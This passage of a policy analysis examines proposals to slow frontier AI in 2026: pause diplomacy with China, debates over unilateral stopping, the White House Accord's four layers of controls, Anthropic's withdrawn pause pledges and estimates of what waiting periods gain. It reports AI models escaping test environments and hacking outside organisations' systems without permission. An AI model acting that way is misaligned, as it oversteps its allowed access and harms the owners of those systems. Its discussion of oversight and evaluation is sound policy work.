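Lifland expects an early pause to make an American offer more credible, since a government would not halt one of its most valuable industries just for show. But no government has tried this with AI, and China might see the pause as a chance to catch up or suspect a trick. Scher and colleagues expect each country to assume that the other is hiding chips, so a pause that outsiders could not check would be a weak signal. The United States would probably have to let Chinese inspectors in before getting a treaty in return.

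An American president might not be able to impose the pause. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A has an alarmed president quickly force the laboratories to comply and bind the country for a decade. The laboratories and data centres are private property, Congress controls legislation and spending, courts would hear the companies' claims, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. China would have good reason to wonder whether a pause that depended on one president would outlast a lawsuit or an election. An act of Congress would be more convincing but take longer.

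The MIRI draft suggests a more cautious sequence, in which countries begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and reach the full halt only at the end. This is closer to how past arms-control agreements developed. The United States would have to do less at the start, but the sequence would not provide the early delay that Lifland wants.

If a pause failed to persuade China, the United States could still turn to Plan B, having lost only the months it spent waiting. But someone would have to decide that talks had failed, and a Chinese government that wanted to catch up would have good reason to prolong them. A deadline would limit the loss, but Beijing would then know how long it had to wait.

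### Whether a pause would help less careful developers

If every country kept to an agreement, no careless developer would gain from it. A secret project that broke the agreement might gain, however, and the plan's supporters do not know how likely such a project is to succeed. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

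Before an international agreement exists, the effect of a pause depends on who stops. A national pause would halt every American company at once, so only foreign developers could pull ahead. A company that stopped alone would also lose ground to its American rivals. Alexander (2026) argued in *Against SURA* that the most careful companies should not stop alone. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that a responsible company must stop whatever its competitors do.

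Alexander also prefers a global pause lasting decades. In case that proves impossible, he wants companies that take alignment seriously to lead the race. Near its end, they could pause together for as long as their joint lead over everyone else allowed, perhaps two months or six, and spend that time on alignment research using very advanced models. A company that stops now gives up this chance, and Alexander thinks stopping does almost nothing to make a global pause more likely.

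Häggström answers that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay it. Alexander's plan would also be hard to carry out, because companies would have to recognise the last safe moment and stop just when they had the most to lose by stopping. If the uncertainty is as great as Häggström believes, they will not see that moment coming. On the other hand, a company that stops alone gives the world little extra time if its competitors are only weeks behind. Mowshowitz and the programmer Vitalik Buterin have also replied to Alexander.

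Alexander's plan also relies on some of the leading companies being careful. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a public statement disputing that Anthropic is one of them. *The MisAnthropic Statement* appeared on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signers say the company warns of self-improving AI that might escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse it of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" although it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

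The organisers set out more specific charges in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (2026) reports that they say Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Anthropic does not appear to have answered the statement directly, though Amodei defended its record in general terms in his essay twelve days later. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company, and sometimes does not.

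The statement had more than 1,000 signers by November 24, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signers include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the Fields Medallist Peter Scholze. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and the founder of the campaign group PauseAI also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who started a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The statement does not ask for a pause, and the variety of its signers is evidence of broad distrust of Anthropic, not of support for a treaty.

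The charge about the pause commitments is the easiest to confirm, since Anthropic did drop them. This weakens any plan that relies on the company to stop voluntarily at a critical moment. But Alexander's argument depends only on Anthropic being more careful than whichever company would replace it in the lead, not on it being safe, and the statement does not address this comparison.

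## The case against slowing frontier AI

Amodei, OpenAI's leaders, Lifland and Häggström disagree about how far to slow AI, but all think it is advancing too fast to be safe. Their opponents include President Trump, his adviser David Sacks, technology analysts and some AI researchers. Some opponents think a slowdown is unnecessary because companies already have enough reason to be careful, or because the danger is small. Others think it would do more harm than good, or that nobody could make it work. These views are independent of one another, and each needs different evidence.

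### Whether companies can police themselves

Sacks chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026. Within about a day of Amodei's September essay, he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down. He reasoned that because they were the frontier, the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was for them "to agree not to build it" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He objected to the companies' wish for a government approval process for new models and relief from antitrust law. He thought an approval process would replace product liability, the law that makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by faulty products.

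Sacks thinks liability and market pressure already give AI companies a financial reason to test their models well, even if no official tells them to, because a developer whose model does damage can expect lawsuits and lost customers. The European Union also relies partly on liability. Constantin noted that from December 9 it will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person will not have to prove that the maker was careless. Sacks also thinks people exaggerate the danger. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

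The administration officially adopted self-policing as its approach on September 29, when six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and Sacks said they were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei also signed but called the accord only "a start".

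Liability works best when accidents are fairly common, easy to trace and small enough for the company to pay for. A lawsuit comes after the damage, and a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it is worth. Liability therefore gives developers the least reason to prevent the disasters that most worry Amodei. The Hugging Face breach exposed a serious failure of control, but a court might have awarded little because the breach did little economic damage.

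AI companies have a mixed record of policing themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back work without a law requiring it, as Sacks said they could. But Basu noted that on the day the companies signed the Accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### Whether the danger justifies a slowdown

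Other critics doubt the forecasts behind the calls for a slowdown. Ben Goertzel, a longtime researcher in artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth of ability), calls the thesis that superintelligence would kill everyone "extremely incorrect". In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026), he also called Amodei's appeal dubious. The technology and business strategy analyst Ben Thompson rejects the premise for a more general reason. In *Frontier Overhangs* (2026), he wrote that he doubts people's ability to foresee the future and has faith that they will work things out along the way.

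Häggström starts from similar doubt but concludes that developers must stop, because he fears a mistake that nobody could correct. Thompson expects people to be able to correct their mistakes. Uncertainty alone does not settle who is right. Thompson's approach has worked for most technologies, including dangerous ones, but it depends on people still being able to respond after the first serious accident.

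The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has argued that the outside world limits the speed of AI development and will continue to do so. If he is right, a deliberate slowdown would add little to the delays that already exist. He made the argument in a 2025 conversation with the researcher Ajeya Cotra, published in Asterisk as *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*. He acknowledged that the claim is too imprecise for a yes-or-no forecasting question, but thought people could test it by comparing several indicators with the predictions of each worldview.

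The conversation took place before the acceleration Amodei reported in 2026. If AI is now speeding up AI research, the outside world is limiting that research less than Narayanan expected. His claim may still hold for hospitals, factories and government offices, which change more slowly than an AI company's code.

Mowshowitz thinks many opponents of the employees' July statement share this expectation of moderate progress. He wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that they want AI to go fast, but "not all that fast", even if the speed they have in mind is extremely fast by historical standards. So part of the dispute is about how quickly AI will improve if nobody intervenes. Someone who expects decades of manageable change has little reason to want to slow AI, but might change their mind after seeing evidence that AI was about to automate AI research.

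### What a slowdown could cost

Critics of a slowdown can cite Amodei's own forecast of cures for most major diseases. If he is right, a delay means some patients will die of illnesses that a more advanced model could have helped cure. Economic gains would also arrive later. Basu reported that Trump expects AI to eclipse the Industrial Revolution and promised on the day of the Accord not to "stifle" it.

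How much is lost depends mainly on the length of the delay. MIRI's proposed halt could last decades and might deny a whole generation those benefits. Far less would be lost in a six-week delay, and people could keep using existing models in the meantime. New drugs must also go through clinical trials, which take years however quickly an AI model designs the drug. If Narayanan is right about outside limits, the case for a slowdown is weaker, but a slowdown would also do less harm, since better models would not have produced the benefits much sooner.

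Thompson also objects that some supporters of a slowdown give people who may exist in the distant future as much moral weight as people alive now. He says this favours safety so strongly that innovation becomes impossible. His objection applies to arguments that count the loss of all future generations, but it does not answer Amodei's worry about AI agents taking over the internet, because that would harm people already alive.

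Trump's main objection is that the United States could lose its lead over China. He ruled out a slowdown within days of Amodei's September essay, telling reporters that the country was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI, wins" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* (2026). China's foreign ministry also objected to the proposals and accused the people behind them of fearmongering.

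In June, Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that too much regulation could lose it (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). Amodei gave a similar estimate, writing that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China (Parekh). If every American company had joined Anthropic's six-week delay while China continued at full speed, the delay would have used up about 15% to 23% of the lead Sacks estimated.

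The administration's position is not entirely consistent. Sacks told the two leading companies to go ahead and slow down, but without the government's help. If slowing down would hand the lead to China, it would do so whether companies acted voluntarily or under a law. His advice therefore makes sense only if he expects the companies to decline, or if he thinks they know better than officials how much they can slow down without losing the lead.

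Critics also fear that a slowdown would concentrate power. Somebody would have to decide which models are too dangerous, and the rules might protect the companies that are already ahead. Sacks accused the companies of wanting an antitrust exemption so they could "form a cartel".

The same fear arose over the summer in a dispute about open-weight models, which anyone can run or modify because their developers publish the trained weights. Amodei had argued that open weights do not necessarily help defenders more than attackers. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, said this looked strange in a week when an open Chinese model had helped Hugging Face fend off OpenAI's strongest model. If a slowdown limited open models as well, companies under attack might have to rely on a few suppliers for their defence. Narayanan's related concern is that many safety measures make society more fragile. He would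 prefer to build resilience, so that people can withstand attacks even when dangerous tools spread.

Mowshowitz concedes that controlling the course of AI means giving some group the power to do so, and that there are reasons to worry about this. He thinks people should work out the best way to do it, because the alternative is losing control of AI altogether.

A fast race could also concentrate power, as the AI Futures Project warns. Whether a slowdown makes this worse depends on its design. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, not to small start-ups. A limit on capability would let followers catch up with the leaders, but a licence that only the largest companies could afford would keep followers out.

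### The money behind frontier AI

In the summer, Axios called building data centres and other AI infrastructure the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. It reported that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI, and that a record one-third of American wealth depended on those shares. A slowdown that disappointed investors could therefore hurt pension savers and other shareholders who have no direct connection with AI.

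The leading companies also need enormous amounts of capital. Anthropic's initial public offering in November raised $81 billion, the most on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). For comparison, the Heritage Foundation's *Why We Can’t Stop (but Must Steer)* cites Stanford University's *AI Index 2025*, which recorded a little over $100 billion of private AI investment in the whole United States. In September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Basu reported that Anthropic, in its leaked prospectus, laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

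A company that has raised money on such expectations will find it hard to tell investors that its next model must wait. Yet Anthropic did so on November 30, eleven days after its shares began trading, and the shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Parekh, citing Reuters, put the early gain at about 8%, to $98.85. The shares had sold for $83 in the offering and dipped below that the week before, but judging by these gains, they had recovered to about $91 or $92 before Amodei published his essay.

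The rise is evidence against the view that investors will punish any delay for safety, but a few hours of trading in a newly listed company cannot show much more. According to Nolan, rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. They might have affected the price, although the company had not confirmed them and some experts doubted them. Investors may also have thought that six weeks would make little difference to profits, or that better security would reduce the risk of a costly accident. They might react differently to a two-year delay, particularly if competitors kept going.

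### Whether anyone could make a slowdown work

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, rejects a halt to AI development because it thinks the economic, military and geopolitical incentives to continue are too strong for anyone to stop it. But it thinks states can steer the technology if they act before increasingly autonomous systems become too hard to govern, which leaves room for some of the oversight that Amodei wants.

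John Strand, who owns the security company Black Hills Information Security, told TechRadar that limits adopted by single companies or countries would be very hard to maintain until China, the United States and the main laboratories were all "sitting at the same table". But he compared the situation to the nuclear arms race, in which rivals eventually had to start discussing limits. His argument counts against most partial slowdowns but supports the international talks that Lifland wants.

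Open-weight models make enforcement harder still. Once a developer has published a model's weights, no government can recall every copy. In *a distillation of ajeya cotra and arvind narayanan*, a condensed version of their exchange, Cotra asks Narayanan whether he would support a pause if a trial showed that AI could guide random high-school students through making smallpox. Narayanan, who objects to a pause under present conditions, replies that one would matter only if open models were not competitive with the frontier. He would support a pause if that condition held and it would make a difference to attackers.

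Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, thinks a pause would be a blunder because developers might have to resume in a worse position. He finds pacing more sensible, but complains that "no one knows what that means" or how to put it into practice. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), he wrote that supporters can easily endorse the idea but find it much harder to defend any of the flawed mechanisms for carrying it out. Amodei's essay twelve days later proposed a waiting period of a specific length, which answers part of the complaint. Leicht expects governments to try pacing anyway once the speed of progress alarms them, and he wants people to design the mechanisms now so that policymakers don't adopt a bad one in a hurry.

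### Whose interests pacing serves

Some critics suspect that AI companies want a slowdown for business reasons. Thompson believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that a slowdown would also solve several problems for frontier companies. He says their models have improved so quickly that other parts of the business have fallen behind, and that a slowdown would give the companies time to close these gaps, which he calls "overhangs".

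One example is the harness, the software that lets a model carry out tasks. Thompson argued in the spring that Anthropic and OpenAI could earn large profits because customers needed a model and a harness designed to work together. He has since become less sure. He built a harness himself, with difficulty, and Microsoft's chief executive told him that Microsoft's harness could switch between models from different suppliers. If customers can replace one model with another this easily, a frontier company has reason to spend less on the next model and more on products that are harder to replace.

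*Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) similarly suggests that spending billions on a race for the biggest models may not be the best sales pitch. Companies have also pressed for rules that would hurt competitors. In July, OpenAI's Dean Ball urged the White House to stop American companies from using Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, as Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI is just software*. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley said of the dispute over Chinese models that "we need to let the free market work". Neither man was discussing a general slowdown, but the episode shows how a company can gain from limits on a competitor's AI.

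In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says he thinks Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests cannot be aligned. He points out that Amodei was worried about AI, but not enough to delay Anthropic's share offering. He also rejects Amodei's comparison between outside evaluators and banking regulators, because banks obey their regulators under threat of serious government penalties.

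Parekh answers that Anthropic's November steps have "real costs attached". The company gave up at least six weeks in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. It stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and moved some of its most senior capability researchers to safety work. Basu reported that Altman also postponed OpenAI's share offering until the company could "make confident safety decisions".

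These costs make it less likely that the calls for pacing are only marketing, but they do not rule out mixed motives. Anthropic describes its measures as experiments, so it can end them, and its shareholders had lost nothing by the first morning. In any case, a company's motives are weak evidence of whether its proposal is good. A law that slowed Anthropic as much as its competitors should be judged the same way whoever suggested it.

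### Slowing the frontier to speed adoption

People who want AI to spread quickly usually oppose a slowdown. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, the writer Venkatesh Rao (2026) argues that they should consider supporting one because it could speed up adoption.

Thompson's overhangs suggest one way this could happen. A hospital or bank that adopts an AI system has to test it, train staff and change how they work. If a new model replaces the old one every few months, managers may decide to wait, or have to repeat much of the work. Slower releases would give them time to use what they had bought. Fewer alarming accidents could also increase trust. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had disagreed with Amodei's September proposal, but at the signing of the Accord he too said that "safety is how trust is earned".

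Rao's argument supports slower product releases more than a halt in research, so it does not address Amodei's worry about self-improvement. Competition could also defeat the plan, since a company that delayed its releases might lose customers to one that did not.

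## Whether voluntary promises hold companies to anything

Sacks expects companies to police themselves, and Amodei relies on them to copy one another's good practices until Congress acts. Both depend on companies doing things that no law requires. The most prominent voluntary promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

### What the companies signed

President Trump signed the Accord, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", on September 29 with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that it is two pages long, one of them for signatures. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the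 text, which starts from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely.

Companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
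2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the system, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but committed to them regardless.

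The clause on hacking followed a series of accidents. Besides the Hugging Face breach, Mascellino mentions four cases in which Anthropic's models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. The controls apply during training as well as after release, so they would also cover research prototypes that a company never plans to release.

The Accord contains no deadline for setting up the four layers, no penalty for failing to do so and no limit on how fast a company may develop AI. It gives no one outside the companies the job of enforcing it, so a company that ignored it would risk only its reputation and perhaps the president's goodwill. Basu reported that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to "a constitution", but a constitution usually has courts to enforce it.

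Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the signing to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Some observers are content with that. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considered the document a positive step in many ways but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

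### How much the four layers could catch

The Accord borrows from the financial audits of large companies but leaves out much of what makes them effective. A financial auditor checks a company's books against detailed public rules, whereas an auditor under the Accord checks whether a company's own controls are "operating as intended". A company with weak controls could therefore pass if they worked as designed. The signers' regular meetings might eventually produce a common standard, which would make the audits more demanding.

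American law also requires listed companies to publish audited accounts, and since the Enron scandal a public board has inspected the auditors. Under the Accord, AI auditors report their findings to a committee of the company's directors, but the company does not have to publish them, so investors and competitors might never learn of a bad result.

The last layer therefore depends on directors who are willing and able to overrule management. OpenAI's history gives reason for doubt. Its board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who oppose him.

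A company can fail to act on a problem that its staff have already detected. If the New York Times was right, OpenAI executives dismissed internal warnings of danger. Under the Accord, such warnings would also reach directors and an outside auditor, which would make them harder to ignore, but the company would still decide whether to stop work while it dealt with the problem.

The Accord has led to little visible action. By October 4, Trump had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The Accord gives no government body, including this group, a role in checking on the companies. Anthropic has started working with outside evaluators, but it had promised this on September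 12, seventeen days before the Accord was signed.

### What embedded evaluators can add

Amodei wrote in November, comparing the Accord with Anthropic's embedded evaluators, that it "advocated similar steps across the industry." The steps are only partly similar, because an embedded evaluator would follow a model through its training, while a company could satisfy the Accord by hiring an auditor to visit once a year and read the documents the company chose to provide.

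An evaluator's day-to-day access matters because outsiders cannot see most of what a company might promise to hold back. Customers can see that a model has not gone on sale, but not whether a training run has begun, how large it is or what researchers are doing with an unreleased model. Companies also postpone training runs for ordinary reasons, such as late chips or faulty code, and could describe the delay as a safety measure. An evaluator who can read internal plans could judge the actual reason for a delay.

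METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face breach, has already shown that an outsider can challenge a company's safety claims with less access than an employee has. In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, automating research and development. Anthropic gave METR additional nonpublic material, but METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

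This is good evidence that an evaluator can depend on a company for access and still criticise it in public. METR objected to Anthropic's argument, and the risk may still have been as low as Anthropic believed. But a company that wants people to trust its model has to make a case that convinces informed outsiders, and in METR's view Anthropic had not.

The episode also shows the limits of the evaluator's role, since Claude Opus 4.6 was already on sale and METR had no power to withdraw it. The evaluators Amodei proposes would arrive earlier, but their duties to check, report and advise would not let them halt a training run or block a release. Their influence depends on who receives their reports and what the recipients can do. Evaluators who report only to management add little to the company's own safety staff. If they may publish, customers, investors and legislators can respond, although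 the company will want to keep some of the evidence secret.

Anthropic also admitted its evaluators voluntarily and could presumably end the arrangement, unless Congress made it compulsory, as Amodei wants.

### What companies have held back

OpenAI and Anthropic have gone beyond promises and delayed some of their work. In each case other work continued.

| Measure | What stopped | What continued | When it ends |
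|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | Smaller reinforcement-learning runs | The largest run restarted on August 28 |
| Anthropic's training delay, announced November 30 | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research | In January at the earliest, after at least six weeks |
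| Anthropic's hold on releases, announced November 30 | General release of new frontier models | Sale of models already released | When its filters against misuse improve |

OpenAI delayed training to make repairs after a specific failure. Companies have a commercial interest in making such repairs, since another escape could damage their systems and bring lawsuits. Amodei said that no incident had prompted Anthropic's delay, which was meant to improve security and alignment. Anthropic's delay is therefore somewhat stronger evidence that a company will give up time as a precaution, although Anthropic also expects to benefit from better security.

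The hold on releases is the easiest of the three to observe, because customers will notice a new model. It also has no fixed end date, so it could become the most expensive. But Anthropic decides when its filters are good enough, and its staff can use unreleased models during the hold, though they must wait 14 days before using them for capabilities research. The hold therefore protects the public from misuse more than it slows research.

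Anthropic's transfer of staff to safety work is harder to classify. It could slow the next model more than a short delay would, because senior researchers are difficult to replace. But outsiders cannot easily tell what they now work on, and the company could move them back without announcing it.

A company can keep introducing new AI products while it makes promises about safety, as OpenAI did on the day of the Accord. While Brockman was at the White House, OpenAI introduced a personal assistant and other products at its annual developer conference. Basu described them as designed to make AI "more persistent, capable and independent" in everyday life.

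Pichai, Zuckerberg and Musk signed the same document as Amodei, but it contained no request to delay a model. Musk and the head of Google DeepMind had also endorsed Amodei's September essay, but doing so required almost nothing of them, so it is weak evidence that Google or xAI would give up six weeks of training.

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic once had a much stronger commitment than any in the Accord. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set capability thresholds, which were levels of ability at which the company could not train a model further or release it without stated safeguards. If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic was to pause. This promise did not depend on competitors doing the same.

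In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. It reasoned that if one developer stopped while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. A developer that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Favaro and Clark made much the same argument in June.

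The argument may be right, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it already had competitors. A promise to pause matters mainly when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and Anthropic withdrew this one as its models were becoming powerful enough for the promise to matter. Executives at other companies that have made similar promises could reach the same conclusion under the same pressure.

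In the April 2025 version of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI publicly reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a clause is more honest than a promise the company may not keep, but it lets the least careful competitor weaken everyone's standards.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies jointly made a similar promise by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to set thresholds for severe risks and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below them. The first signers included Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, five of the six companies that later signed the Accord. The Accord never mentions stopping, so in that respect it requires less of them than they had already promised. The Seoul commitments also had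 a serious weakness, because each company set its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them.

In February, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, but nine months later it delayed its next model anyway. Critics who treated the withdrawal as proof that the company would never slow down were wrong. But the delay does not replace the old commitment. Anthropic chose six weeks because it thought it could tolerate a delay of that length, whereas the 2023 policy would have required it to wait until the safeguards were ready, however long that took. Amodei has also said that Anthropic would stop if it lost faith in building AI safely, but, as with the hold on releases, the company alone would decide whether the condition had been met.

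### What gives a promise force

A company shows that it means a promise by giving something up to keep it. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of commitment than the Accord, because Anthropic is giving up time in a close race, while the Accord mostly commits companies to kinds of oversight that several of them already had in some form. Past sacrifices are an imperfect guide, though, because a company that accepts a six-week delay when it is among the leaders may refuse a two-week delay when it has fallen behind.

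The promise will bind a company later only if breaking it also harms the company. At present the main harm is to its reputation. Anthropic has more to lose than most, because some recruits choose it for its safety practices. Yet it remained a leading company after February and raised a record sum from investors in November, so the damage from dropping its pause commitments was evidently bearable.

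Existing law puts some pressure on companies to keep their promises. American regulators can act against companies that deceive consumers, and shareholders can sue over misleading statements. Anthropic's listing in November exposes it to more shareholder suits. But lawyers need a definite statement to compare with the facts. Amodei described Anthropic's measures as "first steps" that the company hopes "to formalize over time", which would give a court little to enforce.

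California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) goes further by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for a company of Anthropic's size. The law's protection for certain employees who report serious dangers may be more useful, since they are often the first to know that a company has broken its word. The law's effect will depend largely on how the state carries it out. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that California's choices will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

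SB 53 requires a company to follow only the current version of its framework. The company may weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law took effect in January 2026, and Anthropic dropped its pause commitments the following month.

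## How much time the proposed delays would buy

Anthropic will delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, but Lifland estimates that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. He expects waiting periods to delay them longer, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project expect compute caps on AI research to delay them longer still. How much time each measure gains depends partly on how much AI is already speeding up AI research, and the evidence on that is mixed.

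### Why six weeks may shrink to a few days

While pretraining is delayed, Anthropic's researchers can test algorithms and prepare better data, so that the run makes better use of the same chips when it starts. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes Anthropic's own warning that laboratories under a limit on pretraining could use the time to find better ways to train.

AI companies could also put more effort into reinforcement learning. Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which predicted text about equally well after pretraining but had capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which a delay in pretraining does not affect.

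Meanwhile, the company's stock of chips keeps growing. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a forecast posted on the forum LessWrong, assumes that computing power grows by about 180% a year. At that rate, a company would have roughly 13% more computing power after a six-week delay. It could then finish a 90-day pretraining run in 80 days, recovering 10 of the 42 lost days without improving its methods.

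Lifland's estimate of two or three days is the median from the AI Futures Project's computer model of AI progress, and he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because Anthropic may lose its place in the race by pausing for six weeks while barely changing when somebody builds a dangerous model.

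The delay is also meant to give Anthropic time to improve its security, which Lifland's estimate leaves out. If the improvements are in place before the new weights exist, the weights will be harder to steal, however soon the next model follows. One commenter on the post suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay would set the company back very little, but the security work would be just as useful.

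### How a waiting period works

A waiting period holds up the use of a finished model instead of its training. Anthropic's version works like this:

1. Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities.
2. For 14 days, its researchers do not apply the model to work that aims to make future models more capable. They can test it, and they can go on doing capabilities research with older models.
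3. After 14 days, they may use the new model to help build its successor.
4. When the successor is ready, a new 14-day wait begins.

Amodei compares the waiting period to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop" (quoted in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). Control rods keep the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor steady by absorbing neutrons. Amodei worries about a chain reaction in which each model quickly builds a better one.

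Under the law he proposes, a qualified agency could substantially extend the initial delay of 60 to 90 days. The rule would cover a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities". If the agency read that phrase as a comparison with only the immediately preceding model, a company could make many small improvements and never have to wait.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes rules that would close this gap. A company would compare each checkpoint, a saved version of a model from some point in its training, with the last model that had completed its wait, so small steps would add up. It would then send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the checkpoint's exact weights. Until a set number of days had passed, staff could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90,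 because some faults, such as those that appear only when many copies work together, take longer to find.

Under this proposal, the company could keep training the model during the wait. annawang considered blocking training too but decided against it, because companies would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and better algorithms would pile up, ready for use as soon as the wait ended.

A dishonest company could still use a new model for research and label the work as something else. Some cases would be unclear even to an honest company, such as a request to speed up software used both to serve customers and to train models. Auditors would therefore need to see what staff ask the model to do, which requires much more access than checking a date.

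### What the estimates say

The AI Futures Project estimates the delay to two milestones. The first is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The second is Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which would beat the best human experts at virtually all tasks and could do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock separately ran the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

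| Length of wait | Delay to Superhuman AI Researcher (Lifland) | Delay to TED-AI (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Lifland's figures are medians from wide distributions, and he is highly uncertain about them. For the longer wait, he assumes the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which he calls generous. For the shorter one, he assumes Anthropic keeps waiting throughout the takeoff, the period in which AI rapidly improves itself. Anthropic has not promised to continue its experiment that long.

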